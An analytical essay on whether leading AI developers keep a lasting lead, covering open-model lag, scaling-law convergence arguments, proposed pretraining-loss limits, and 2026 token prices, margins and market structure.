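In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. If other leading developers did the same, open models could eventually match every closed model on sale. The measured lag of open models would then fall to zero, even if Anthropic and the others kept much better models private. A long pause would also make it harder to catch up by distillation, because challengers need access to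 a model to collect its answers.

Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which could shrink its actual lead too. Readers could not tell from the public lag alone whether a leader had slowed down or had stopped selling its best models.

### Whether the next good model is open

A challenger can catch up without releasing its model's weights. In mid-November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it says rivals the best American models, but did not release the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). If Alibaba is right, a Chinese developer is close to the frontier, but people who need an open model are no better off.

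Since mid-2024, Alibaba has published most of its models but kept its best ones closed, according to Epoch AI. Other companies have changed course. Mark Zuckerberg argued in a July 2024 essay that open models were the way forward. By April 2026, Meta's newest model, Muse Spark, was closed, though the company said it planned to publish open versions eventually. Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after the success of DeepSeek-R1.

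A company that is well behind has little to lose by publishing its model, because few customers will pay much for the fifth-best closed model, and a free one attracts attention. It gives up more by publishing once it has nearly caught up, so open models could stay some months behind even if one of the companies that now publish them reached the frontier.

So far, some companies have kept publishing as their models improved. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and still released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. In July, the stock market valued Zhipu at $65 billion, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. Investors evidently expect far larger profits later, and they may eventually want the company to charge for its best work. Moonshot, which has told investors that it also plans to list in Hong Kong, could face the same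 pressure.

The lag on a given day can depend on one developer's decision about whether to release a model's weights. If Moonshot had kept the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro to itself, the lag on 3 December could have been as long as Ergo's 177 days instead of 93, even though Moonshot would have had the same model.

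## Whether greater spending buys a lasting lead in ability

The leading developers could keep their lead of a few months indefinitely if they kept outspending everyone else and the extra money kept improving their models. If extra money buys less and less improvement, they will still reach each ability first, but they won't keep a lasting lead. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the returns do diminish in this way. They compare a leader that raises its training budget every year with a small developer that never spends more than $1,000 on a model, and conclude that the two end up with models of nearly equal ability.

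### Prediction loss

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text by giving every possible token a probability. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a penalty of zero, one half gives 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30. Prediction loss is the average penalty over a long text that the model has not seen.

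Some researchers instead use perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.7 is a perplexity of about 5.5, which means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a guess among five or six equally likely tokens.

Loss falls in a regular way as compute rises. Gundlach and colleagues use a formula from earlier research known as the Chinchilla scaling laws, where *C* is the number of operations in the training run:

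loss = 1,070 ÷ *C*^0.155 + 1.7

Even a perfect model would have a loss of 1.7, because human writing is partly unpredictable. More compute reduces only the excess above that level, and each further reduction of the same size takes more compute than the last. Ten times the compute cuts the excess by 30 percent, and halving it takes nearly 90 times the compute.

### A fixed budget against a growing one

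Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much calculation per dollar, and better algorithms make each calculation 2.8 times as effective. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92-fold a year without any increase in spending. The leader also increases its spending each year. Training compute grew about fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022. Better chips account for a factor of 1.4, which leaves a factor of 5 ÷ 1.4 = 3.57 for spending. The leader's effective compute therefore grows 3.92 × 3.57 = 14-fold a year.

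Both start with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 operations and gives an excess loss of 0.85. Raising each growth rate to the power of 0.155 shows that the small developer keeps 80.9 percent of its excess loss each year and the leader keeps 66.4 percent. The gap between them after *t* years is:

gap = 0.85 × (0.809^*t* − 0.664^*t*)

| Year | Leader's budget | Small developer's loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
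|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 2 | $12,700 | 2.26 | 2.08 | 0.18 |
| 3.3 | About $70,000 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $336 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

At first the leader improves faster and the gap widens. But the leader soon has little excess loss left to remove, and after 3.3 years the small developer improves more each year than the leader does. By year ten, the leader is spending 336,000 times as much as the small developer, but its model typically gives the right token only about 9 percent more probability than the small developer's model does.

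The date of the peak comes from setting the gap's rate of change to zero:

peak year = ln(ln 14 ÷ ln 3.92) ÷ (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3

The starting budget does not appear in this formula, so the gap peaks in the same year for richer developers, but the peak is smaller. If both developers began at $100 million and nothing else changed, the gap would peak at about 0.03. The leader could not sustain its spending growth for long, though. After ten years of growing 3.57-fold a year from $100 million, it would be spending $34 trillion on one model, more than a quarter of the world's GDP.

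The exponent matters much more. An influential 2020 paper, whose first author was Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, put it at 0.057 instead of 0.155. With that value, the gap peaks at about nine years under the formula (Gundlach and colleagues give roughly ten). The maximum gap is still about 24 percent of the excess loss at the start, because the exponent affects only the timing. The decline that took until year ten in the example would take until year 27. Both exponents lead to convergence eventually, but the smaller one could leave one company with the best AI for decades.

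Even in the faster version, the small developer falls further behind in time. Its model in year ten is as good as the leader's was in year 5.2, which puts it nearly five years behind. The gap in loss is small only because the leader improved so little in those five years.

### What a small gap in loss is worth

Gundlach and colleagues also give a formula for how much text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95 percent confidence, which of two models predicts better. The observer would need about 13 tokens when the gap is 0.20 and 30 tokens, or a sentence or two, when it is 0.09. An ideal observer could therefore still tell the models apart easily in year ten, when the gap is 0.09.

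Average prediction error can also obscure important abilities. Few tokens in ordinary text are answers to arithmetic problems, so being unable to do arithmetic raises a model's average error only slightly, but getting those few tokens right requires learning the rules of arithmetic.

Gundlach and colleagues therefore converted loss into scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The gap in scores also rose and then fell. For tasks that required five right answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasted longer, because a slightly higher error rate lowers the chance of success more when every answer has to be right.

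They also considered someone who runs models on a fixed budget instead of training them. This person catches up much faster. If running costs fall ninefold a year, then after a year the same budget can run a model nine times as large, and a well-trained model of that size takes about 81 times as much compute to train. But somebody else has to train that model and make it available. The ninefold rate is at the optimistic end of later estimates, including those in *The Price of Progress*, which the same three researchers also worked on.

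The paper's evidence from real models was mixed. The best models costing between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens had been catching up with the best models at any price. But when models were grouped by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap was constant or growing.

### Measures with a ceiling and measures without one

In July 2026, all three researchers helped write a second paper, in which the conclusion depends on the choice of measure. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) consider any smooth measure of ability that never falls as compute rises, and ask whether a developer whose compute grows faster keeps an advantage on it in the long run.

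If the measure has a ceiling, the advantage shrinks towards zero, because both developers' scores approach the same maximum as they use more compute. Negative loss is such a measure, since it rises towards −1.7 as a model improves, and the result in the earlier paper follows directly.

A measure without a ceiling converges only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. To see why, take the growth rates from the example. After *t* years, the developers' compute has grown 14^*t*-fold and 3.92^*t*-fold. The logarithms of those numbers are *t* × ln 14 and *t* × ln 3.92. The difference between them gets bigger every year, but their ratio is always 1.93. Taking the logarithm again turns a constant ratio into a constant difference, ln 1.93, or 0.66. A measure that grows at exactly this rate therefore leaves the leader a fixed advantage for ever. The gap closes on a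 slower measure and keeps widening on a faster one. (The proof assumes that the measure's growth settles into a regular pattern.)

The logarithm of the logarithm of compute grows extremely slowly. To raise it by 0.69, a developer has to square its compute, for example from 10^20 operations to 10^40. Few useful measures without a ceiling are likely to grow that slowly, so the practical question is usually whether a measure has a ceiling.

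### Test scores, nines and task lengths

Two developers' models can converge on one measure and diverge on another. Suppose the small developer's model makes a mistake on one step in 100 and the leader's on one in 1,000, and some years later the rates are one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. The difference between the error rates has shrunk from 0.9 percentage points to about 0.1, but the small developer's model now makes mistakes 100 times as often as the leader's, up from 10 times.

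| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Small developer's score on single steps | 99% | 99.9% |
| Leader's score on single steps | 99.9% | 99.999% |
| Gap in score | 0.9 points | 0.1 points |
| Gap in nines of reliability | 1 | 2 |
| Steps the small developer's model can do | 69 | 693 |
| Steps the leader's model can do | 693 | 69,300 |

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 99 percent is two nines and 99.9 percent is three. The last two rows of the table give the length, in steps, of a task that a model finishes without a mistake half the time. This length is 0.693 divided by the model's error rate per step. The small developer has almost caught up on the test score but has fallen much further behind on the length of task its model can complete.

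Fogelson and colleagues connect these measures to compute through loss. If a model's excess loss on each token is small, its error rate on a question is roughly that loss multiplied by the number of tokens in the answer. Gaining one more nine therefore requires cutting the excess loss to a tenth, which, with an exponent of 0.155, takes 2.8 million times the compute. The leader, at 14-fold annual growth, would gain a nine every 5.6 years, and the small developer would gain one every 10.9 years.

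Real models have improved much faster than the scaling law predicts. In the METR data that Fogelson and colleagues use, the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every seven months, so it grows tenfold in about two years, which is equivalent to one more nine of reliability. The scaling law leaves out whatever explains the difference, including reinforcement learning. The task-length calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent and that one mistake ruins the task, but a good agent can notice and fix an error.

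Fogelson and colleagues use METR's data to compare the frontier with a developer that stopped raising its budget when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. With their constants, the gap in success rates on four-hour tasks peaks at about 47 percentage points around 2028 and almost vanishes by 2040, while the gap in task length keeps growing without limit. They present these results as an illustration, not a forecast.

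A rival does much better if its spending grows as fast as the leader's. If the leader always has ten times the rival's compute, the leader's error rate is always lower by the same proportion, and the leader's model can do tasks about 1.4 times as long. That is not far below the ratio of 1.74 that Mozilla found between closed and open models, but the similarity may be a coincidence, since the calculation again leaves out reinforcement learning.

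### Which measure resembles power

Much economic work has what Pilz and colleagues called a performance ceiling, a level beyond which greater ability adds no value. Once a payroll program gets every payslip right, for example, an employer gains nothing from a more capable model. For this work, greater spending lets a developer reach the ceiling sooner but doesn't give it a lasting lead.

Small differences in reliability matter more on long projects. A model that makes one mistake in 1,000 steps completes a 1,000-step job about 37 percent of the time, while one that makes one mistake in 10,000 steps completes it about 90 percent of the time. Their test scores would differ by less than a tenth of a point. If the job is very valuable, such as designing a drug or improving an AI model, the developer with the more reliable model can sell something that its rival can't.

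Fogelson and colleagues use chess to show that extra ability can stop mattering against one opponent but still matter against another. Any cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so a bigger computer adds nothing for someone who only wants to beat humans, but it can still help against another program. A common rating method gives each player a strength, and a player's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. If the leader's program has a strength of 9, the small developer's 1 and a human 0.01, the leader's program beats the small developer's in nine games out of ten. The two programs would still appear to have converged if they were judged only by their games against the human, which they win 99.9 percent and 99.0 percent of the time.

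Studies of several board games found that strength on this scale rises as a power of training compute, so a developer would win an ever larger share of games against a rival whose compute grows more slowly. The pattern may end as both programs approach perfect play, particularly in a simple game. Military competition resembles a match between two programs more than a match against a human, because the enemy also adapts and buys better AI. There is no known perfect way to fight a war, so any ceiling may be far off. But armies also depend on weapons, factories and geography, which a better model can't quickly replace.

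Some rewards go entirely to the best competitor, however small its lead, as can happen with government contracts and automated trading. Mathematical arguments about performance ceilings don't cover these cases. The reward depends on how the competitors' abilities compare, so two models' scores could converge on every test while the slightly better model still wins every contract.

More compute also lets its owner run more copies of a model. If two countries have equally good models, but one has enough chips to run a million copies and the other only a thousand, the first can search far more software for flaws or run far more experiments. Fogelson and colleagues leave open how much a growing budget for inference would widen the gap in economic returns. The ability to run more copies may be a more lasting advantage than having a better model, since copying a rival's methods doesn't provide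 the chips to run them.

The biggest spenders will therefore probably have an economic advantage in research and direct competition, but not in old and routine work, which will be open to nearly everyone. In a set of slides called *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, the same title as the 2025 paper, Thompson expects AI to become much more democratised in the coming years. The later paper, which he co-wrote, supports that expectation only for abilities with a ceiling.

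### Prediction loss as a limit on AI

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use prediction loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. Under his proposal, companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

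Pachocki published loss figures for 13 OpenAI models, measured on some of the company's own code that it had kept out of their training. Loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open problems in mathematics, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). These values are below the earlier formula's floor of 1.7 because that floor applies to a different kind of text.

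Published scores have improved unevenly rather than along the smooth curve of diminishing returns. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved for nearly three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and began improving again with GPT-5.3. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, Mowshowitz thinks nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from later stages of training.

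Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is partly an artefact of how OpenAI took its measurements, and recent models do train on more code. But Ivanov measured open-weight models on web pages, code and other text in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, and the choice of text made little difference to the main result.

Kaplan (2026) responded to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. Companies can also change the measured loss by adjusting how they train or test a model. If a limit covered only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

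Kaplan's figures show that loss can be a poor guide to a model's ability. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored 137, below o1, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140.

Ivanov estimated how much models improve when their pretraining loss stays the same. He fitted an equation to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its pretraining loss and release date. Scores at a constant loss rose 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight score rose 13.3. About half of the progress (interval 35 to 75 percent) would therefore continue under a limit on loss. Ivanov warns that closed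 models may behave differently, especially if a limit gave their developers a reason to focus on improving them in other ways.

A limit that only the leading developers observed would also help others catch up. The leaders would have to stop lowering their loss at a set point, while anyone outside the agreement could keep improving until they reached or passed it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, still favour a limit, but they point out that leaders would go on discovering better algorithms without using them. Rivals could then improve quickly if somebody leaked or stole those algorithms, and the leaders could jump ahead again if the limit ended.

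### What reinforcement learning changes

The argument for convergence assumes that both developers' models are learning to predict the same human text. Prediction error on that text has a floor, so the leader eventually runs out of things to learn from it. Reinforcement learning removes this limit in fields where a computer can check the result. A model can try new proofs or programs, keep what works and learn skills that no human writer has shown it. Gundlach and colleagues accept that their conclusions are uncertain for models trained this way.

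Spending on reinforcement learning might give developers a lasting lead if they can keep creating harder problems. But rivals have adopted the method itself quickly. DeepSeek did so within months with R1, which scored almost 140 on Epoch AI's index in January 2025, a month after the company's V3 scored 133.

The same pattern may hold among the leading American companies. A December 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* pointed out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. The post suggests that both companies gained the same one-off increase in speed from large-scale reinforcement learning and that Anthropic gained it later, although many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents helping with research. If the post is right, OpenAI's early start gave it an advantage for about a year, after which Anthropic overtook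 it.

### Compute, algorithms and secrecy

Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute. A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that because McCandlish said only "most", the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

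These figures are a problem for rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 operations could miss some capable models, and Anthropic has recommended lowering it to 10^25 for large developers.

Algorithms may also be improving faster than Gundlach and colleagues assumed. Their 2.8-fold annual gain comes from earlier research. In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that training efficiency was growing about sixfold a year. Whether the higher rate helps the small developer depends on who gets to use the better algorithms. The equations from the $1,000 example give these results:

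| Yearly gain from algorithms | Largest gap in loss | Gap in year ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold for both | 0.20, after 3.3 years | 0.09 |
| 6-fold for both | 0.15, after 2.4 years | 0.03 |
| 6-fold for the leader, 2.8-fold for the small developer | 0.28, after 2.9 years | 0.10 |
| 2.8-fold for the leader, none for the small developer | 0.55, after 5.8 years | 0.49 |

When everyone shares in progress, faster progress closes the gap sooner. If the leader keeps part of the progress secret, the gap widens for some years but still closes. Complete secrecy hurts the small developer much more, because better chips are then its only source of improvement.

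Some algorithms give larger gains in larger training runs, so they help the leader more even when every developer knows them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture of experts makes a training run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient but makes one of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. According to Fogelson and colleagues, this advantage has the same effect as faster growth in the leader's spending, so smaller developers would still catch up on abilities that have a ceiling, but later.

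Complete secrecy seems unlikely while researchers change jobs and open-weight developers publish their methods, but partial secrecy is already normal. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than other developers do, though it can't see their data. If that is true, its advantage comes from knowing how to use compute as well as from having more of it. The experiments that produce this knowledge also need compute, so a rich developer keeps an advantage in research. But several well-funded rivals can afford a single training run of under 10^26 operations, and once they learn the methods, they won't have to pay for all the experiments that led to them.

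## Whether buyers treat models as interchangeable

The best model gives its developer power over buyers only if they notice the difference and pay for it, so the three views imply different markets. If the spread view is right, buyers should be moving most of their work to open-weight models, and closed developers should have to cut prices to keep their customers. If the concentration view is right, the best models should have high prices and wide margins, and a few developers should take most of the revenue. If the shift view is right, margins on tokens should shrink as buyers move freely between suppliers, and profits should come from products or hardware instead.

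### List prices in 2026

During 2026, top-end models became more expensive and the rest became cheaper. The table shows list prices per million tokens, with input first and output second.

| | Start of 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best model on general sale | $5 and $25 (Opus 4.5) | $8 and $40 (Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI's flagship | $1.75 and $14 (GPT-5.2) | $8 and $40 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
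| Anthropic's mid-range model | $3 and $15 (Sonnet 4.5) | $2 and $10 (Sonnet 5.5) |
| Anthropic's small model | $1 and $5 (Haiku 4.5) | $0.10 and $0.50 (Haiku 5.5) |

The December prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*. Haiku's tenfold price drop applies only to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, and longer prompts cost five times as much.

The top price rose because Anthropic and OpenAI each added a model above their existing range. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June at $10 and $50, and kept that price for Fable 5.1 in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6 Astra. In November both companies cut the price to $8 and $40. Meanwhile, the Opus line, which used to be Anthropic's best, went from $5 and $25 to $4 and $20.

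The rise in prices also depends on the starting point. In August 2025 Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4.1, and in December 2025 OpenAI charged $21 and $168 for a Pro version of GPT-5.2, according to TestingCatalog (2025). The best models of December 2026 are cheaper than both.

A developer's own cheaper models also limit what it can charge for its best one. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 was better than Fable 5 at many tasks, at half the price.

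By December, Anthropic and OpenAI charged identical list prices at three levels: $8 and $40, $2 and $10, and $0.10 and $0.50. Anthropic had planned to raise an introductory price of $2 and $10 to $3 and $15 after August, according to an earlier Anthropic price list, but Sonnet 5.5 went on sale at $2 and $10. The identical prices could reflect competition, or they could mean that each company follows the other and neither wants to start a price war. Margins are a better guide, because fierce competition would push prices down towards running costs.

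### What the list price leaves out

Two models with the same list price can cost different amounts to use. Anthropic's models since Claude 4.7 split the same text into about 30 percent more tokens than its older models did. Text that makes a million tokens for Sonnet 4.5 makes about 1.3 million for Sonnet 5.5, so processing it as input costs $2.60 instead of $3. That is a fall of 13 percent, although the list price per token fell by 33 percent. Processing the same text with Fable 5.2 costs $10.40, more than twice as much as with Opus 4.5.

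Discounts for repeated text matter even more for agents, which keep rereading their own work. Suppose an agent reads 3 million tokens, 95 percent of them stored from earlier steps, and writes 10,000. Anthropic charges 20 cents per million stored tokens for Fable 5.2, and OpenAI charges 40 cents for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies charge $10 per million tokens to process and store new text. If both models use the same number of tokens, the job costs about $2.47 with Fable and $3.04 with Astra, which is 23 percent more.

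Buyers usually don't treat models as interchangeable. Willison (2026) noted in September that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had found GPT-6 Astra cost less than half as much per task as Claude Fable 5 for the same score on a coding index. Both models had the same list prices at the time, $10 and $50. A buyer who cared only about that score would have had good reason to choose Astra.

### Revenue and margins

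Anthropic's revenue growth makes clear that customers were not leaving it for cheaper models in large numbers. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* later put the figure at $65 billion.

Estimates of Anthropic's margins are less consistent. Nishball and colleagues estimate that its gross margin on inference rose from 38 percent to over 70 percent in early 2026. Anthropic had just cut the price of Opus by two-thirds, so higher prices don't explain the increase. Better chips and software lowered its costs, and most of the volume moved from Sonnet to the more expensive Opus. Customers who wanted only a good enough model would have had no reason to switch to Opus.

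PitchBook (2026) used data on Anthropic's compute use to estimate a gross margin of only about 44 percent for the second quarter. Accounting could explain part of the gap. Futurum Group notes that Anthropic reports revenue gross, which makes its revenue look larger than that of companies that report net. Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company, which keeps $25, and running the model costs $30. Anthropic is left with $45 either way. If it counts the whole $100 as revenue and the cloud company's share as a cost of sales, its gross margin is 45 percent. If it counts only the $75 it receives, the margin is 60 percent.

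Even at a 44 percent margin, the price is about 1.8 times the running cost, whereas Bertrand's price war would push it down to the running cost. But Anthropic projected an operating profit of only $559 million for that quarter, a margin of about 5 percent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Anthropic was using the margin on tokens to pay for research and the next model. All these figures predate Anthropic's public filing in October, and most are outsiders' estimates.

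### A better model or a shortage of chips

Wide margins can mean that buyers think one model is better than the others, or that no seller has enough chips to take its rivals' customers. Nishball and colleagues think both are true. They say Anthropic was already turning customers away in May by limiting Claude Code to subscriptions of $100 a month or more and blocking other companies' agent software from using its subscriptions.

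Nishball and colleagues report that margins were also widening at hosting companies such as Fireworks and Baseten. Model quality can't explain this, because several hosts can run the same open-weight model. In a market with spare capacity, hosts would have to pass any fall in costs on to customers, so the wider margins suggest that capacity was short.

DeepSeek's prices support the same conclusion. *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (Zieminski, 2026) reports that in early August the V4 Pro model cost $0.435 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens. On 16 August, DeepSeek introduced separate peak and off-peak rates. *Models & Pricing* (DeepSeek, 2026) lists V4 Pro output at $1.98 off-peak and $3.96 at peak times, which are weekday office hours in Beijing. These prices are 2.3 and 4.6 times the old one. The model is the same at all hours, so peak use probably costs more because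 DeepSeek's chips are busiest then.

Some of the increase did not last. Yotta Labs (2026), a vendor, reports that DeepSeek replaced its smaller V4 Flash in September with V4.1 Flash, at $0.15 and $0.60 off-peak. V4 Flash had cost $0.14 and $0.28 before the August rise and $0.22 and $0.66 after it.

But a shortage can't explain why some models cost so much more than others. In May, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 cost $0.95 and $4, while Opus cost $5 and $25. If buyers had thought the two were equally good, they would have bought all the available Kimi tokens before paying five or six times as much for Opus.

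In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models within about a week of each other, and both charged a fifth less than before even though memory and chips were still scarce. This was a small test, but it suggests that competition between sellers of similar models lowers prices somewhat even during a shortage. Nobody has cut prices to anywhere near those of open-weight models.

Xing argued in *AI Token Futures Market* (March 2026) that developers were selling tokens far below marginal cost to win customers. The estimates of Anthropic's margins contradict this in its case, though some other sellers may have been doing it. The chip shortage probably raised every seller's margins, while buyers pay more for the best models because they can see a difference. If so, the hosts' margins should shrink first once there are enough chips.

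### What OpenRouter's traffic shows

On the OpenRouter marketplace, open-weight models generated 69.1 percent of the tokens that could be classed as open or closed, according to Tunguz in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. Their share has grown sharply since 2025.

Most spending may still go to closed models. Closed models earn about twelve times as much as open ones for the same amount of use, according to Mozilla's figures for the whole market. If that ratio also held on OpenRouter, closed models would account for about 84 percent of spending there, with 31 percent of the tokens.

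A rising share of tokens for open-weight models also doesn't show that anyone has switched to them. Suppose a company uses a million tokens of Claude a month to write software, then starts sorting its email with an open-weight model, which uses 9 million tokens a month. The open-weight share of its use goes from zero to 90 percent, but the company still uses as many Claude tokens as before.

OpenRouter's data is not a good sample of the market. Tunguz describes its users as developers who can switch models quickly and compare prices daily. Someone who has settled on one developer's models has less reason to buy through a reseller. The data also leaves out ChatGPT subscribers and companies that run open-weight models on their own machines. Mozilla put open-weight models' share of all AI use at roughly a third, about half their share on OpenRouter.

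Buyers often keep the model they have even when they could switch. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, writes that they switch less often than most coverage suggests. Many companies set up an open-weight model once, find that it meets their needs, and never replace it. Such a company might have been happy with any of five models when it first chose, but a year later it may ignore a cheaper one because switching would mean testing everything again.

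Many customers use several models at once. Anthropic recommends Haiku for simple tasks, Sonnet for most routine work and Opus for the most complex reasoning. Cursor could lose OpenAI's models without much trouble because it mostly used others. Such customers can treat models as interchangeable for one job and insist on a particular model for another, so a single figure for how easily buyers switch would not mean much.

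### Similar scores, different results in paid work

Models with similar benchmark scores can differ a great deal in how well they complete whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares several newer models on this index and on other tests.

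| Model | Remote Labor Index | Software engineering (FrontierSWE) | Using a computer (OSWorld) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 69.9% | 89.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 62.3% | 87.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 65.5% | 79.5% |
| Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 56.3% | 83.5% |

Fable 5.2 is only about two points ahead of Opus 5.5 at using a computer, but it completes almost twice as many freelance projects to a professional standard. This may be because small differences in reliability add up over a long job. If a project had 20 parts, success rates of 95.7 and 92.5 percent on each part would produce roughly these results.

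This helps explain why people pay for the best model. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token as Opus 5.5. Suppose an attempt at a project uses $10 of tokens with Fable and $5 with Opus. At the success rates above, the tokens cost about $24 per acceptable project with either model. But someone has to check each attempt, and if that takes $40 of their time, an acceptable project costs about $121 with Fable and $211 with Opus. The price of tokens matters less when the checker's time is more valuable.

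Anthropic chose which tests to publish, and its comparison does not include GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out days later. The lead may also be brief, since Fable 5.1 was behind both rivals only two months earlier. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 on a test of business workflows, by 53.9 percent to 51.4, and the cheaper Opus 5.5 came out slightly ahead of it on one ranking of office work. Careful buyers may therefore want different models for different jobs, which is another way models are not interchangeable.

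### Lambert's two markets

In an Interconnects essay, Lambert predicts that the market will divide in two. He expects a few closed developers to sell the best models at high margins, in an oligopoly like today's cloud market. Their customers would be people whose output visibly depends on the quality of the model, such as programmers who work with agents all day. He would pay $2,000 a month for these tools. Closed developers can also fit the model, its software and its hardware closely together, which is harder to do with an open model that has to run on everyone's systems.

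Open-weight models would form the second market. A company needs a model that is good enough for a particular repetitive task, a host to run it, and perhaps another firm to fine-tune it. It can choose between several suppliers for each, so competition keeps prices low. Lambert thinks this market will be worth much more than OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but that a great many companies will share the revenue.

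Price changes in 2026 broadly fit this division, since a new expensive tier appeared and the price of Anthropic's small model fell tenfold. But closed developers are also competing hard at the low end. Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna both list at $0.10 and $0.50, less than DeepSeek charges for V4.1 Flash even off-peak. The models may differ in quality and in how many tokens they use, so Haiku is not necessarily cheaper for a given task. Still, the market seems to divide more by how hard the work is than by whether the model is closed or open. If closed developers can match open-weight prices for easy work, AI can become cheap without people being able to run it themselves.

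Lambert also predicts that closed developers will gradually stop selling their best models by the token, or will delay selling them that way, to save scarce compute for more profitable products and to make distillation harder. So far, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are on sale by the token, although Anthropic restricts its Mythos models to vetted customers. His prediction covers the next five to ten years, so it is too early to say he is wrong. If he is right, buyers of the best AI will increasingly have to buy the developer's whole product, as the shift view expects.

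### What commodity trading would require

In a real commodity market, a buyer can order a standard grade from any seller and use a futures contract to fix the price months ahead. A company that expects to use a lot of tokens next year could then agree on a price now and be protected if the market price rose. Xing proposes such contracts for a "Standard Inference Token" and estimates in a simulation that they could make a company's costs 62 to 78 percent less volatile if demand for AI surged, though that result depends on the price swings Xing assumed.

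Xing applies five conditions for a successful futures market from a 1986 study by Black. Xing thinks three are met: the existing market is large, the product can be standardised, and there is no other way to manage the risk. The other two, that enough buyers want protection and that prices rise as well as fall, are doubtful because token prices have mostly fallen, and a buyer who expects a lower price next year has no reason to lock in today's. DeepSeek's August price increase and its peak rates are early signs that prices can move both ways.

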